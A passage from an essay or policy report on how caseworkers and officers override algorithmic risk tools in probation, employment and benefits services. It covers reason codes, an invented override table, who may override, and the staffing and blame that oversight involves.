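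The most common discretionary reason was substance abuse, which the tool already scores, so officers may have been counting it twice. In an earlier study of the same system, *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten noticed that other reasons, such as electronic monitoring or unpaid fines, seemed to be about the officer's workload. An officer may well need more time for someone with an electronic tag, but she should be able to get it without classifying him as higher risk. Officers gave their reasons in free text, and when the researchers sorted them, they found that 45% of the overrides filed as discretionary fell under one of the policies.

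A short list of reason codes would have made this easier to see. In a hypothetical example, an employment service offers a programme to people whose risk of staying unemployed is above 50%. The tool recommends it for a group with scores of about 60%, but advisers send 400 of them to look for work on their own, giving one of three reasons for each.

| Reason code | Overrides | Found work (override right) | Stayed unemployed (override wrong) | Share wrong |
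|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a job offer with a start date | 120 | 102 | 18 | 15% |
| Has a new qualification missing from the file | 80 | 44 | 36 | 45% |
| Seems motivated | 200 | 84 | 116 | 58% |

Overall, 43% of the overrides were wrong, which is below the 50% cutoff, but job offers account for most of that success. The service should keep accepting a job offer as a reason to override. It should stop accepting "seems motivated", because these people did almost exactly as badly as their scores predicted. The new qualification looks useful, but with only 80 cases the true share of wrong overrides could be anywhere from about 34% to 56%, so the service should wait for more data.

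Once a reason for overriding has proved reliable, the service can add it to the tool. If the registration form asks about job offers, the next version of the model can use the answer, and advisers won't have to make the same correction 120 times. Advisers should then stop overriding because of job offers, or they will count them twice. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban give the example of a tool that regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need. They want senior staff to fix the tool so that caseworkers don't have to adjust each decision.

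The invented table is useful because everyone in it went without the programme, so the service could see how they did on their own. Selective labels still limit what the service can conclude. Advisers may have kept people off the programme only when their job offers were firm, and put those with doubtful offers on it. If so, the 15% is weak evidence about job offers in general, and the service can't assume that everyone who ticks the new box will do as well.

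Overrides in the other direction are harder to judge, because the programme itself may change the outcome. The federal results have this problem too. In the earlier study, officers contacted low-risk people they had moved to the top level, or people who knew them, about three times a month, compared with once a month for other low-risk people. Both groups had a rearrest rate of about 4%, so either the officers were wrong about the people they moved or the extra supervision worked. The overall rearrest rate has to be the same under the original and adjusted levels, because both sort the same people, so Cohen and colleagues' reply that the rates match doesn't show which explanation is right.

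Randomly varying the recommendation, as McLaughlin and Spiess suggest, would help separate these explanations. It would be easier to defend when the decision is about a job-search course than when a child may be in danger.

Some advisers will also use a code that is always accepted for cases that don't fit it. Asking for the employer's name and a start date would discourage this for job offers, but requiring that kind of evidence would also exclude real knowledge that is hard to document. The agency therefore needs to keep an "other" code and have someone read what advisers write under it.

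### Who may override

The simplest rule is to give every adviser the same discretion. It is easy to explain, and clients don't lose out because they happened to see someone with less discretion. But the bail study found large and fairly stable differences in how well judges used their discretion, so equal discretion lets weaker decision-makers keep making mistakes.

An agency could instead make advisers earn the authority to override, but their skill is hard to measure. Suppose an office has ten good advisers, whose overrides are right 60% of the time, and ten poor ones, whose overrides are right 40% of the time. Each makes 25 overrides a year, and anyone with more wrong than right loses the authority. By chance alone, a good adviser has about a 15% risk of losing it, and a poor one has about a 15% chance of keeping it. The office would misjudge about three of the 20 advisers each year, even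 if it knew whether every override was right.

An agency usually can't rank advisers fairly by their override records, partly because their caseloads differ. An adviser who takes the most complicated clients may have a worse record because her decisions are harder. Ranking also gives advisers a reason to override only in safe cases, or to quietly change the tool's inputs, as the Wisconsin caseworkers did, so that no override is recorded.

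Clients may also object. If Marta's appointment happens to be with an adviser who has lost her discretion, the adviser can't take Marta's father's stroke into account, while another carer gets a place because his slot was with an adviser who still has discretion. An adviser who can no longer act on what people tell her also has less reason to ask. She may come to feel like a clerk and leave, and if she stays, she can't make the overrides that would show she has improved.

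Deciding which reasons justify an override is fairer, and statistically easier, than deciding which advisers may make one. Twenty advisers who make 25 overrides each produce 500 cases to learn from, so the agency can judge a common reason long before it can judge any one adviser. It can still give each adviser her own results privately, as training.

The usual compromise is to have a second person approve each override. Federal probation required supervisors to do this, and the adjusted risk levels still predicted less accurately than the original ones. The study had no comparison group without supervisor approval, so the adjusted levels might have been even less accurate without it. But if officers raise risk levels because they fear blame for a new crime, a supervisor who would share the blame has little reason to refuse. Approval is more likely to help if the second person has different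 incentives or knows something the first doesn't.

Team decisions bring in more knowledge but take much more staff time. A 15-minute discussion of a report among five people uses 75 minutes. That may be reasonable for a child-protection referral, but an employment service couldn't spend that long on every job seeker. It could reserve team discussion for overrides whose reasons can't be coded and for decisions that are hard to reverse.

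### Time, inputs and blame

An adviser can't use private information that she never had time to hear. If an agency with 10,000 clients a year adds 20 minutes to each interview, it needs about 3,300 more hours a year, or roughly two full-time advisers. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban warn that the cost of proper oversight will probably reduce the savings an agency hoped for from the tool. They want staffing to rise with the number of automated decisions, and suggest that agencies consider presuming in the applicant's favour when reviews fall behind. Their recommendations draw on existing research and a workshop with officials, advocates, experts and benefit recipients. They acknowledge that research hasn't established which kinds of oversight work best for benefits.

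They also want staff to see the information the applicant supplied, as well as the system's interpretation of it. Advisers could then correct wrong inputs, as they do in Sweden. Advisers could also read the main inputs aloud and ask the client whether they are right, which takes a minute or two and catches errors that staff couldn't find from the file alone. The agency should record the old value, the new value and the source of each correction. Otherwise it can't tell whether an adviser corrected a mistake or changed the inputs until she got the answer she wanted.

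Targets that reward advisers for closing cases quickly can undo these measures, because they encourage advisers to agree with the tool, which takes less time than overriding it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that agencies avoid such incentives and look into any sudden fall in the number of overrides.

Fear of blame is harder to remove. If Albright is right that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the person who makes it, then advisers who depart from them need some protection too. The agency could promise not to discipline advisers for a bad outcome if they checked the facts and recorded an accepted reason for the override. It can't stop newspapers from blaming them, but it can control its own reviews. If it investigates only the overrides that went wrong, advisers will soon learn to follow the tool, so it should also review cases in which they followed a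 bad recommendation.
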